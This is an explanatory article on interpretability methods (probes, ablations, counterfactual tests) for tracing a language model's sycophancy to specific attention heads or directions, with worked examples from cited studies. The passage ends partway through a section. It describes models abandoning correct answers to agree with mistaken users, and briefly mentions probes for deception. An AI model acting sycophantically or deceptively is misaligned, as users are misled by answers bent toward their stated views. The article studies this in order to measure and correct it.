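# Causal evidence for attributing a language model's response style to a specific internal component

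## What it means to attribute a response style to a component

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible token (a word or a piece of one) is to come next in a text. To write an answer, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. A response style is a regularity in the manner, rather than the content, of a model's answers, such as agreeing with nearly everything users say, hedging, or writing six paragraphs where one would do. Response style is distinct from the information the model has, since a model can have the right answer available and still defer to a user who is wrong.

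Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, often attribute a response style, such as agreeing with the user, to one component of the network. If that component produces the agreement, an engineer can turn it down and leave the rest of the model alone. But if its activity is only correlated with agreement, turning it down will either have no effect or do damage elsewhere.

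### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a running vector, a list of numbers, at every token position in the text. In GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model, the list has 768 entries. This running vector is the residual stream. The network consists of layers stacked one after another, and each layer adds its output to the stream. In the notation of *From Concepts to Components* (2025), layer *l* performs the update

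$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{l,h} + m_l$$

where $r_l$ is the stream at one position after layer *l*, $a_{l,h}$ is the output of attention head *h* (one of *H* in the layer), and $m_l$ is the output of a block called the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A head that puts most of its weight on the user's words "I believe the answer is B" can carry information about those words to the position where the model is about to answer. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The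 numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into one score, or logit, per token in the vocabulary, as *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) sets out. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

Because layers only add, the stream at any depth equals the initial token vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have contributed so far. (This leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step that *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats as approximately a change of scale.) Each component's contribution is therefore a separate term in the sum, which an experimenter can delete before letting the remaining layers run. But later components take the whole sum as input, so deleting an early term also changes many later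 ones, and the components' effects on the answer can't be separated as cleanly as their terms in the sum.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers also look for directions, which are vectors in the space of possible activations. Projecting the stream onto a direction measures how strongly the current state points that way, and adding or subtracting the direction can shift behavior. Other directions may shift the same behavior too. Barez and colleagues note that a known direction steers models toward or away from refusing, but other internal structures may matter just as much.

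*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) contrasts neural networks with weather, brains and economies, because an experimenter can measure and alter every number inside a network exactly. Getting from those numbers to a claim such as "this head makes the model agree with people" takes further work.

### One claim, three links

The running example is a model that agrees with whatever view the user states, which researchers call sycophancy. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, built a clean version from four-choice science questions. In one example, the model correctly answers (D), helium, when asked the question alone, but answers (B), hydrogen, when the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)". The team kept only questions on which the model made this switch, and used the wrong option that swayed the model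 most on each. Their results therefore concern how the model switches and give little information about how often it does. The work is a preprint on three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Suppose someone now claims that component C implements an agreement heuristic, a learned rule of thumb by which a stated view in the prompt shifts the answer toward that view. The claim has three links:

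- *Response*: C's activity changes when the user states a view.
- *Influence*: changing C's activity changes how far the model agrees.
- *Mediation*: the effect of the stated view on the answer passes through C.

An experimenter tests for response by comparing C's activity on pairs of prompts that differ only in the stated view, and for influence by changing C while keeping the prompt the same. To test for mediation, which involves both, the experimenter leaves the view in the prompt, sets C to the value it has when the view is absent, and checks whether the agreement disappears.

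A component can respond to the prompt and influence the output without mediating the prompt's effect on the output. For example, an attention head might respond weakly to the user's view, and might produce agreement when an experimenter activates it ten times as strongly as any real prompt does. If a different head produces the agreement in ordinary conversations, testing only the first head's response and influence would lead to the wrong attribution.

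A component with all three links may still be mislabeled. It may track something that correlates with the stated view, such as the length of the prompt, a turn of phrase or the topic. It may produce the word "yes" or the letter B regardless of the reason for saying it. Or it may matter for all text, so that changing it disrupts agreement along with everything else.

Chen and colleagues tested the "emits the letter" possibility by adding a comparison in which no user states a view but the option labels swap places, so that the correct answer moves from (D) to (B). In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the heads that mattered from layer 17 onward mattered in both comparisons, and a head's effect in one strongly predicted its effect in the other (correlation 0.85). Those late heads respond to the user's view, influence the answer and mediate the switch, but they seem to output whichever answer the model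 has already computed. A set of earlier heads had an effect only when the user had stated a view, which makes them much better candidates for the heuristic. To check that these heads were not just copying a letter or a word, the team had the user describe the wrong answer without using any of its words (hydrogen became "the lightest and most abundant element"), and eight of the ten most influential early heads stayed the same.

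Mechanistic Validity's *Causal Evidence*, a page on a project site that names no author, points out that an intervention cannot show whether a component computes a signal or only passes it along. Cutting a wire, for example, stops a signal that the wire did not compute. Chen and colleagues say the early heads "carry" the opinion, which appropriately avoids claiming that the heads compute it.

The label for the heuristic may also be wrong. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models defer to claims from every type of source tested, and more strongly when the framing makes the source look trustworthy. C might therefore weigh claims from any source in the prompt, including the user, in which case "agrees with the user" would be too narrow a description. The description can also be too broad. Chen and colleagues find that a largely different set of heads is involved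 when the user only asks "Are you sure?" and proposes no answer, with four of the top ten in common.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Three properties turn these worries into measurements. C is necessary for the style if the style weakens without it, sufficient if C's activity alone brings the style about, and specific if intervening on C changes this style and leaves related behavior alone. Barez and colleagues propose a formula for each, given some score for the style averaged over a set of prompts:

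$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{score with C replaced}}{\text{score of the intact model}}$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\text{score with everything except C replaced}}{\text{score of the intact model}}$$

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{size of C's effect on the style}}{\text{sum of the sizes of C's effects on the style and on control behaviors}}$$

"Replaced" means that the experimenter overwrites the activity with some reference value, such as an average over many prompts.

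In a hypothetical example, the intact model agrees with 80 of 100 mistaken users, and with 20 after C is removed. Necessity is then 1 − 20/80, or 0.75. But the model might have chosen the same wrong answers on 20 of the questions without a user suggesting them. In that case, removing C eliminated all the agreement that users caused, yet the formula still gives 0.75. If a style has a background rate, that rate must be subtracted from both counts before necessity is calculated.

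Sufficiency in this strict sense suits whole circuits better than single heads, because a network with everything but one head overwritten can barely write a sentence. Studies of single components usually test a weaker form of sufficiency. Researchers copy C's activity from a run where the model agrees into a run where it would not have agreed, leave the rest of the network working, and check whether the model now agrees. A component can pass this test without being necessary, since other routes through the network may produce the same style. A component that is part of the normal route can also appear unnecessary if another takes over when it is removed.

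A component's specificity score depends heavily on the control behaviors used to calculate it. If removing C moves agreement by 60 points and each of four control behaviors by 5, the score is 60/80, or 0.75. With twelve such controls, the score falls to 0.5 even though C is the same. The choice of controls matters more than the number. Factual accuracy is an obvious control for sycophancy, and Chen and colleagues report that disabling their early heads leaves it largely intact. This is evidence against general damage, but it doesn't show that hedging or length would also be unaffected.

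### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions onto a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to interpretability and insist that evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. Much of the field's wording is hard to reconcile with this rule.

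Association means that two things tend to occur together. Suppose a researcher records C's activity over many conversations and finds that it predicts whether the model will agree. This shows that agreement is decodable from C, but not that the model uses C to agree, because an earlier layer might encode something else, such as the user's confident tone, that causes both C's activity and the agreement.

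An experiment at the rung of intervention sets C to a chosen value and measures how often the model agrees. If that rate differs from the rate in the untouched model, the researcher may say that this change to C shifts agreement, on average, on prompts like these. The result does not establish that C is *the* agreement mechanism or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt. Changing the prompt is also an intervention, so the response link belongs at this rung if the experimenter adds and removes the stated view, and at the rung of association if she only sorts existing conversations.

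A counterfactual claim applies only to one particular case. For example, in this conversation, where the model changed its answer from helium to hydrogen, it might have kept helium if C had been inactive. Joshi and colleagues regard necessity for a given input as a counterfactual claim, and argue that ordinary interventions can't establish it because they lack a model of what stays fixed while C changes.

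This objection arguably has less force for a network that runs without randomness. Geiger and colleagues treat such a network as a deterministic causal model, in which the prompt and the weights fix everything else. Rerunning the same prompt with C altered then seems to show what would have happened, at least for the replacement value the experimenter chose. But chat systems usually pick each token partly at random, so two runs of the same prompt differ even when nobody has changed C. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) handle this in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* by treating sampling as adding a random number to each token's logit and choosing the token with the highest total. They infer random numbers that could have produced an observed answer, then rerun the altered model with the same numbers. Their method assumes a particular form for the randomness, which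 interventional data cannot confirm, because two causal models can give the same results for every intervention and still differ on what would have happened in a single case. They also found that narrowly targeted edits changed unrelated continuations when the random numbers were held fixed.

### Giving a style a number

None of these tests can start until the style has a score. The most precise is a margin on the first token of the answer. Chen and colleagues end each prompt with the beginning of a reply, "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token has to be a letter. They then subtract the logit of the user's letter from the logit of the correct one. The margin, written Δ, registers shifts too small to change the answer, and it gives mediation a natural scale:

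$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{view}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{view}}}$$

Here "plain" is the run without a stated view, "view" is the run with one, and "patched" is the run with a view in which C has its plain-run activity. Zero means restoring C had no effect, and one means it fully restored the original preference. Values can fall outside that range, and Barez and colleagues warn that such ratios are unreliable when the denominator is close to zero. Researchers can also compute this kind of preference partway through the network. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) does so layer by layer and reports that the preference shifts toward the user's wrong answer at around layers 16 to 19.

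The drawback is that the prompt permits only a letter, so a model that would otherwise output "many people think so, but" cannot.

The simplest alternative is to count the words, hedging phrases or analogies in an answer. Counting takes little effort and is repeatable, but it doesn't account for meaning, so "perhaps" counts as a hedge even inside a quotation.

When a label depends on an answer's meaning, researchers usually have a second language model, called a judge, assign it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models, of 3 and 4 billion parameters, this way. The models answered freely, the user replied "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and a judge marked the answers before and after that reply. The paper defines the sycophancy rate as the share of initially correct answers that become incorrect, which was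 40.7% for Gemma-3-4B. The same switches occurred on 21% of all questions, so a rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

A response style is harder to attribute to a component than a one-letter answer because the style is spread over hundreds of tokens. Every token the model writes becomes input for the next, so an intervention that changes only the first word can change the whole answer. If a model is made to start with "Absolutely", three agreeable paragraphs may follow simply because text that begins that way tends to continue that way. Researchers then can't tell from the full answer's score whether the component sustains agreement throughout or only affects the first word. It is also not obvious where to intervene. For a one-letter answer, the natural place is the last position of the prompt. A long answer adds a new position with every token, and intervening at all of them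 risks making the text incoherent. Incoherent text doesn't agree with the user, so a careless judge may count it as a successful removal of sycophancy.

A margin can be measured in a single pass through the network, while a judged answer takes hundreds of passes and a call to another model, and yields only one yes or no, which is subject to the judge's errors. Testing a thousand attention heads with judged answers therefore takes a lot of compute. This helps explain why so much of the causal evidence concerns single letters and short factual answers, but these are not what people usually mean by a style.

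## Probes: reading a style from activations

Before intervening on a model, researchers usually use a probe to check whether its activations predict the style. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a vector of activations and predicts a label, such as whether the model will give in to the user. Training one takes little compute because it needs only stored activations and labeled answers. A probe can show only that activations and style are associated, which is the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation.

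### Fitting a direction

Suppose the style is capitulation, in which the model drops a correct answer because the user objects. The researcher runs the model on a few hundred conversations that contain such an objection and stores the residual stream vector $h$ from one layer and one token position in each. A person or a judge model then labels each final answer as "gave in" or "held".

The simplest probe is the difference between the two groups' average vectors:

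$$w = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i \in +} h_i \; - \; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j \in -} h_j$$

Here $n_+$ conversations show the style and $n_-$ do not. The score for a new conversation is $h \cdot w$, and a higher score predicts that the model will give in. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) used this method on models of up to 70 billion parameters. The method requires no training, but $w$ includes every average difference between the groups. If the conversations in which the model gave in are also longer, part of $w$ will reflect length.

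The other common choice is logistic regression:

$$P(\text{style} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

An optimizer adjusts $w$ and the constant $b$ until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Unlike a difference of means, logistic regression can give less weight to a direction along which both groups vary widely, but this flexibility also lets it fit chance patterns in the data. Genadi and colleagues trained one such probe per layer and reached 99.6% accuracy in the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B, although steering worked mainly through attention heads.

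Accuracy can be misleading when one label is common. If a model holds its answer 80% of the time, a probe that always predicts "held" is 80% accurate. Many studies therefore report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Others report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each label, so guessing gives 50%.

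### Before or after the answer

In these models, the state at a token position depends only on the text up to that position. A probe at the last token of the prompt therefore uses the state from before the model has written any of its answer. At the end of the answer, the state can contain information about every word of it, so a probe there may just detect that the model has already written "you're right".

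Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested how far word choice could explain their probe results in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. In their conversations, the assistant corrects a false claim or declines to endorse an opinion, the user objects with a phrase like "That's definitely wrong", and the model replies. Probes on activations at the marker that ends the reply reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98 in two models of 8 and 12 billion parameters. A classifier trained only on weighted word counts from the replies reached 0.84 to 0.97. For factual claims in Gemma-3-12B, the probe scored 0.98 and the word-count classifier scored 0.97. The activations may still contain information that the word counts miss, but a margin of 0.01 is weak evidence for it.

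Vennemeyer and colleagues compared reading positions in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Their directions for sycophancy had AUROCs of 0.97 on arithmetic and 1.00 on common factual claims at the end-of-reply marker, but only 0.68 and 0.56 two tokens earlier. The team takes this as a reason to read at the end, where the state summarizes the whole reply. For claims about what causes the style, the difference is more a reason for caution. In this dataset, sycophantic agreement means repeating a false statement and genuine agreement means repeating a true one, so a direction that only tracked whether the finished statement was true would also separate them. The paper leaves open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

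Some researchers probe activations partway through the reply. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), the main score for sycophancy probes covers only the first 5 to 10% of each reply. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a paper on detecting deception, feeds the model the same reply under an honest and a dishonest system prompt, and the probe has to predict which prompt the model received. Because the reply is identical, its wording can't separate the two cases. The team also drops the last five tokens of the reply so that the probe never sees whether the statement turns out true. However, the probe may be detecting the instruction rather than any intention that the instruction produces.

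Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, probed four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters for sycophancy as they worked toward an answer. The probes' balanced accuracy was 55 to 68% at the last prompt token and 73 to 78% at sentences that made the user's wrong answer much more likely. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during reasoning and that the prompt does not determine it in advance, but accuracy of up to 68% before any reasoning is well above chance. The later rise may also partly reflect the greater amount of text available by then. At such sentences, a word-count classifier roughly tied with the probe in one model and beat it by almost 9 points in another.

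A probe on the last prompt token cannot use the finished answer, but it can still use information about the question. If a model gives in more often on geography questions than on music questions, a probe that detects geography will score above 0.5, even if the model has no internal signal for giving in.

### Scores that come from the probe

A residual stream has thousands of entries, but a study of style may have only a few hundred labeled answers. With more dimensions than examples, some direction will separate almost any two groups of answers, even randomly assigned ones. The difference of means has this problem too, although it involves no training, because each example is included in the average later used to score it.

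The size of the effect is easy to estimate for pure noise. If activations have $d$ independent entries with equal variance, the AUROC on the same examples that produced $w$ is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right)}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,536 entries and 26 examples in each group, this is 1.0 to many decimal places, while new examples would score 0.5. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have entries, so the effective $d$ is smaller and the inflation less extreme.

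Testing on held-out examples solves the problem only if those examples are really new. Suppose a researcher asks each question four times, with a different objection each time, and randomly splits the conversations into training and test sets. Most test conversations then have a near-duplicate in the training set. If the model gave in three times on a question about Venus, a probe can predict the fourth response just by recognizing the question. This problem, called leakage, may affect Duszenko's results, because 1,462 of the sycophantic sentences in one model came from at most 509 conversations. The paper describes its splits as balanced by label, which would not by itself keep sentences from one conversation in the same split.

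In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's score comes from the probe itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

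A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could have memorized most of its answers. Selectivity also complicated the comparison between ELMo's layers, because linear probes on the first layer were 0.6 points more accurate than those on the second but 5.4 points less selective.

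Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the baseline for probing, but the method has critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe that scored 74.5% on random tags. This made it appear the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the false assumption that a representation can't help a probe learn random labels. A vector that clearly identifies a word makes its tag easier to memorize.

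A response style belongs to a whole answer, so researchers can't test a probe against random tags assigned to individual words. They instead shuffle labels within whatever grouping the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) labels each state from a reasoning chain by whether copying it into another run succeeds. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so the researchers shuffled labels only among states at the same position. Probes with real labels beat those with shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another, so position alone could not explain their success. For capitulation, the equivalent control shuffles labels among answers to the same question.

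### A capitulation direction that failed its controls

Aamir and Bin Adil, two independent researchers, applied most of these safeguards in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, a September 2026 preprint on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Each model answered trivia questions, received one of four scripted objections, and answered again. When the first answer was correct, Qwen then committed to a wrong one in 41.8% of conversations and Llama in 43.1%. Qwen gave in most often to "Are you sure?" and Llama to a user who said the answer was upsetting.

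Substring grading, a common shortcut for labeling answers, marks an answer correct if it contains the right answer's text. But a model that gives in often names the answer it is abandoning, as in "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus". A judge model that graded the final committed answer found more capitulation than substring grading did, by about 18 percentage points in Qwen and 24 in Llama. Labeling a probe's data by substring grading would therefore have put many conversations in the wrong group. The judge also separated wrong answers from replies that retracted the first answer without committing to another, and these retractions were excluded when computing the direction.

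An early version of the authors' code searched the judge's verdicts for the word CORRECT. Because INCORRECT also contains that word, the code reported that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had answered every question correctly. The authors caught the error because the result was impossible. They audited the judge by hand but did not compare it with a full set of human labels.

The authors read the residual stream at the last prompt token, before the second answer began, at every layer. To remove the effect of the question, they used only questions on which the model had given in to at least one objection and held out against another. They took the difference of means within each question and averaged over all $Q$ questions:

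$$w = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left(\bar h_q^{\,\text{gave in}} - \bar h_q^{\,\text{held}}\right)$$

Topic and difficulty cancel because both averages come from the same question, but the wording of the objection does not, so a probe could still do somewhat better by detecting which objections tend to work.

To prevent leakage, each round of the test left out one question, computed $w$ from the others, and scored the conversations about the missing question. The procedure was repeated with 20 random shuffles of the labels within each question, to measure what scores meaningless labels produce with the same amount of data. The criteria for success were set before the test was run. The held-out AUROC had to reach 0.70 and exceed the shuffled average by at least two standard deviations.

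| Data | Conversations | AUROC on the data used to fit | AUROC on held-out questions | Shuffled-label threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, pilot | 52 | 0.81 | 0.53 | within shuffled range |
| Qwen, full sample | 355 | 0.62 | 0.582 | 0.574 |
| Llama, full sample | 313 | 0.71 | 0.548 | 0.581 |

Without held-out questions, the Qwen pilot and the full Llama sample would both have seemed to show a real effect. The pilot scored 0.7 to 0.8 at every layer, which was a warning sign because a method that fits noise would do the same. As the Qwen sample grew from 52 to 355 conversations, the score on the fitted data at the selected layer fell from 0.79 to 0.62. Under the noise formula, a pilot score of 0.79 implies about 17 effective dimensions, and 17 dimensions with the larger sample give a score of about 0.62. The match may be partly luck, since the formula treats conversations as independent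 and the study's direction averages over questions.

Llama's held-out score was no higher than shuffled labels can produce. Qwen's score narrowly exceeded its threshold, but it came from the best of 28 layers. The shuffled-label scores averaged 0.504, which suggests that they were not also selected from the best layer, so even Qwen's small excess may overstate the signal.

A failed search could also mean that the code was broken. As a positive control, the same procedure distinguished prompts that contained an objection from prompts that did not, with a score of 1.000 in both models. This rules out a gross error but is weaker evidence of sensitivity, because adding an objection also changes the prompt's length and format, which makes the difference very easy to detect. The spread of the shuffled scores is more informative about sensitivity. By the paper's estimate, a true AUROC of 0.62 to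 0.65 would have cleared the threshold comfortably.

The study shows only that, in two very small models, a single linear direction at the last prompt token did not predict capitulation well enough to meet the study's standard. Capitulation might be readable from individual attention heads, at later positions, or in larger models, and it might take a nonlinear or multidimensional form. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the prompt and the weights fully determined whether each model would give in, and the information must have been somewhere in the network.

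The authors planned to remove the direction and measure the effect on answers only if it passed the probe test. It didn't, so they never ran that experiment. Testing readability first is a reasonable way to save effort, but steering doesn't logically require it. If the model's states barely vary along a direction in ordinary conversations, that direction would fail a probe, but pushing the states along it could still change the answers.

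### Information the model does not use

A probe can pass all of these tests and still pick out information that has no effect on the answer. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, an earlier language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear classifier to detect a grammatical property, deleted the directions it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no classifier beat guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words.

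A linear probe identified the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label. When researchers removed that information from BERT's final representation, word-prediction accuracy barely changed, going from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing part-of-speech information cut it from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage from removal, although six points are too few to establish one. The researchers suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, so the result shows only that the later computation did not depend on them.

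The drops in performance are harder to interpret, because deleting hundreds of directions damages a network whatever they encode. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments. With the original removal method, deleting random directions did more harm than deleting the same number of targeted ones in two of the three. Two methods that are more precise, deleting one direction per grammatical category, did more harm than random deletion in all three. This criticism doesn't affect the phrase-boundary result, since excessive damage can't explain why performance didn't drop.

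A sound probe result can show, for example, that a linear probe at layer 12 predicts from the last prompt token whether the model will give in on new questions of the same kind, and does so better than shuffled labels or a classifier that sees only the prompt's text. The probe may not work as well on other kinds of question. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe that Baez and colleagues trained on factual capitulation scored 0.91 on new factual cases but 0.61 when the user was defending an opinion. Such results don't establish that the model "represents" capitulation, and the claim that it uses the probe's direction is stronger still. *Case Study*, a page on probing from the Mechanistic Validity project, compares probing to testing whether a drug binds to a receptor, which does not show that the drug has any effect.

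Even a better probe could not show whether a network uses the direction that the probe found. Two networks could be identical up to layer 12 and always give the same answers, even though one computes its answers from that direction and the other ignores it, using a second copy of the same information elsewhere in the residual stream. A researcher would collect the same activations and labels from both at layer 12, so any probe would score the same on both. To tell them apart, the researcher has to change the activations along that direction and see whether the answers change.

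## Ablation: removing a component

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a component to produce a style is to ablate (remove) the component and see whether the style weakens. Later layers still need a vector where the component's output used to be, so every ablation substitutes another vector, and the result depends on which one the experimenter chooses.

### Four kinds of replacement

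Let $a(x)$ be the output of component C on prompt $x$, let $h$ be the residual stream at one position, and let $v$ be a unit vector.

| Ablation | Replacement | What the altered run shows |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $a(x) \to 0$ | The answer if C added nothing |
| Mean | $a(x) \to \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a(x_i)$ | The answer if C added its average output whatever the prompt |
| Resample | $a(x) \to a(x')$, with $x'$ drawn at random | The answer if C had processed some other prompt |
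| Directional | $h \to h - (h \cdot v)\,v$ | The answer if the stream did not point along $v$ at all |

Zero is often a value C never produces. A head may add nearly the same vector on every prompt, and later layers may depend on that vector. Zeroing the head then damages the text even though the vector carries no information about the user. Mean ablation keeps this constant part of the output and removes only what varies with the input. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* also points out this difference.

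Mean ablation can give misleading results if the prompts used for the average are poorly chosen. If the user states a view in all of them, the average includes C's usual response to a stated view, so replacing C's output with that average could leave the agreement intact even if C causes it. Resampling has a similar problem when the other prompt also contains a view. Its results also vary with the prompt drawn, so researchers average over many draws. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also defines a counterfactual version, which takes the replacement from a chosen neutral prompt instead of a random one.

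Directional ablation acts on the residual stream, so it removes everything along $v$, whichever components wrote it. Later layers can write it back unless the experimenter repeats the ablation at each of them. Zero may also be an unusual value for the projection on $v$. Suppose the projection is 21 when the user states a view and 19 when the user doesn't. Setting it to 0 moves the state about ten times as far as stating a view does. A less disruptive version sets the projection to its average, which would be 20 in this example.

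### Why they give different answers for the same head

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these replacements on a single scale. They take a pair of prompts that differ only in the property of interest and measure how far an ablation moves a component's activity, relative to the difference within the pair. For a prompt $x$ with a stated view, its partner $x'$ without one, and a replacement value $r$, the dose is

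$$k = \frac{a(x) - r}{a(x) - a(x')}$$

A dose of 0 leaves the component unchanged, and a dose of 1 gives it the activity it has without the view. Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 with the view and 2 without it. Zero ablation is a dose of 1.5, which lowers the activity below its level without the view. If the neuron's average activity is 3, mean ablation is a dose of 0.75. Resampling from a prompt on which the activity is 5 is a dose of 0.25. An experimenter who used all three methods correctly could therefore report three different effects for the same neuron.

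Some of the disagreement comes from rescaling rather than from the component's role. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the smaller divisor amplifies everything that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) shows this for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Zeroing the head sometimes raised the logit of the correct next token, even though the head had been pushing that logit up. No other head or MLP could respond to the change, so the rescaling alone caused the increase.

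Zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes agree. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of math word problems. Performance fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a gap well within the variation between samples. Running both takes little extra work, and if they agree, the replacement value is less likely to have produced the effect.

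### What a drop in the style shows

If agreement falls when an experimenter removes C, the result supports the claim that C's normal output was necessary for the model's usual rate of agreement, but only on the prompts and with the replacement value tested. *The Neuroscience Lens*, another page from the Mechanistic Validity project, treats "necessary under zero ablation" and "necessary under resample ablation" as separate claims, which seems right because the size of the intervention can differ so much between the two.

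The drop does not show that C computes the agreement heuristic, because C may instead supply something that many computations need. The clearest example is the residual stream at layer 0, since ablating it ruins every answer. A less obvious example would be a head that carries the user's latest message to the position where the answer begins. Removing it would reduce agreement, but also the model's ability to follow instructions or answer the question.

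*The Neuroscience Lens* recommends double dissociation, a test from the study of brain injuries. The experimenter looks for one component whose removal reduces agreement but not hedging, and another whose removal reduces hedging but not agreement. If both exist, neither can be a component that every behavior depends on. The page also proposes training the behavior out of the model and checking whether the component changes, and notes that researchers rarely do this. Some studies omit even the much simpler check of comparing the drop in the behavior with the drops from removing randomly chosen heads.

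### Broken text counted as success

A drop in the measured style can also occur because some outputs are no longer coherent answers. In a hypothetical example, an experimenter collects 80 answers before and after ablating an attention head, and some of the later ones are degenerate, such as a single phrase repeated to the end.

| | Agree | Disagree | Degenerate | Agreement among all answers | Agreement among valid answers |
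|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 56 | 24 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| After | 40 | 10 | 30 | 50% | 80% |

Agreement fell by 20 points across all 80 answers, and the necessity formula gives 1 − 50/70, or about 0.29. Among valid answers alone, agreement rose by 10 points, so necessity is negative. If the ablation had made the model less sycophantic, some agreeing answers should have become disagreeing ones, but disagreements fell from 24 to 10.

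The 80% figure is also an unreliable estimate of the head's effect. The ablation may break text more often on prompts where the model would have disagreed, which would raise the agreement rate among the remaining valid answers without changing any of them. The experimenter can check this by looking up the model's original answers to the 50 prompts that still have valid answers. If 40 of those original answers agreed, the rate on that group did not change. Readers can do this kind of arithmetic themselves if a paper reports all three counts rather than only "agreement fell from 70% to 50%".

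*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of heads whose joint removal makes a model's writing resemble a particular language disorder, as judged by a classifier. Leaving one head out of the set undid the effect for 4,484 of 4,600 heads. But according to the paper, a change counts as undoing the effect whether it repairs the answer or breaks it. Single heads appeared to have a smaller effect on a 15-item test. The intact models had a median of 8.5 items correct, and removing the heads cut this to 4. Restoring the best single head the researchers tried raised it only to 5.5, while restoring all of them raised it to 8.

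### Why a null result is weak evidence

When C is removed, later components can make up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. C may therefore matter even if agreement doesn't fall after the ablation.

In an early example from 2022, researchers studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". A few attention heads, called name movers, help the model continue with "Mary". When the researchers removed these heads, other heads started doing the same job. The researchers suspected that this was due to dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity.

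In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, which ruled out dropout as a general explanation. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, ablated one layer at a time by resampling, and measured how much every later layer then contributed to the model's preferred next token. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLPs that normally lower the preferred token's logit lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The team cautioned against inferring from a weak ablation effect that a component is unimportant.

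Rushing and Nanda extended this to single heads and ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the gap between two numbers:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

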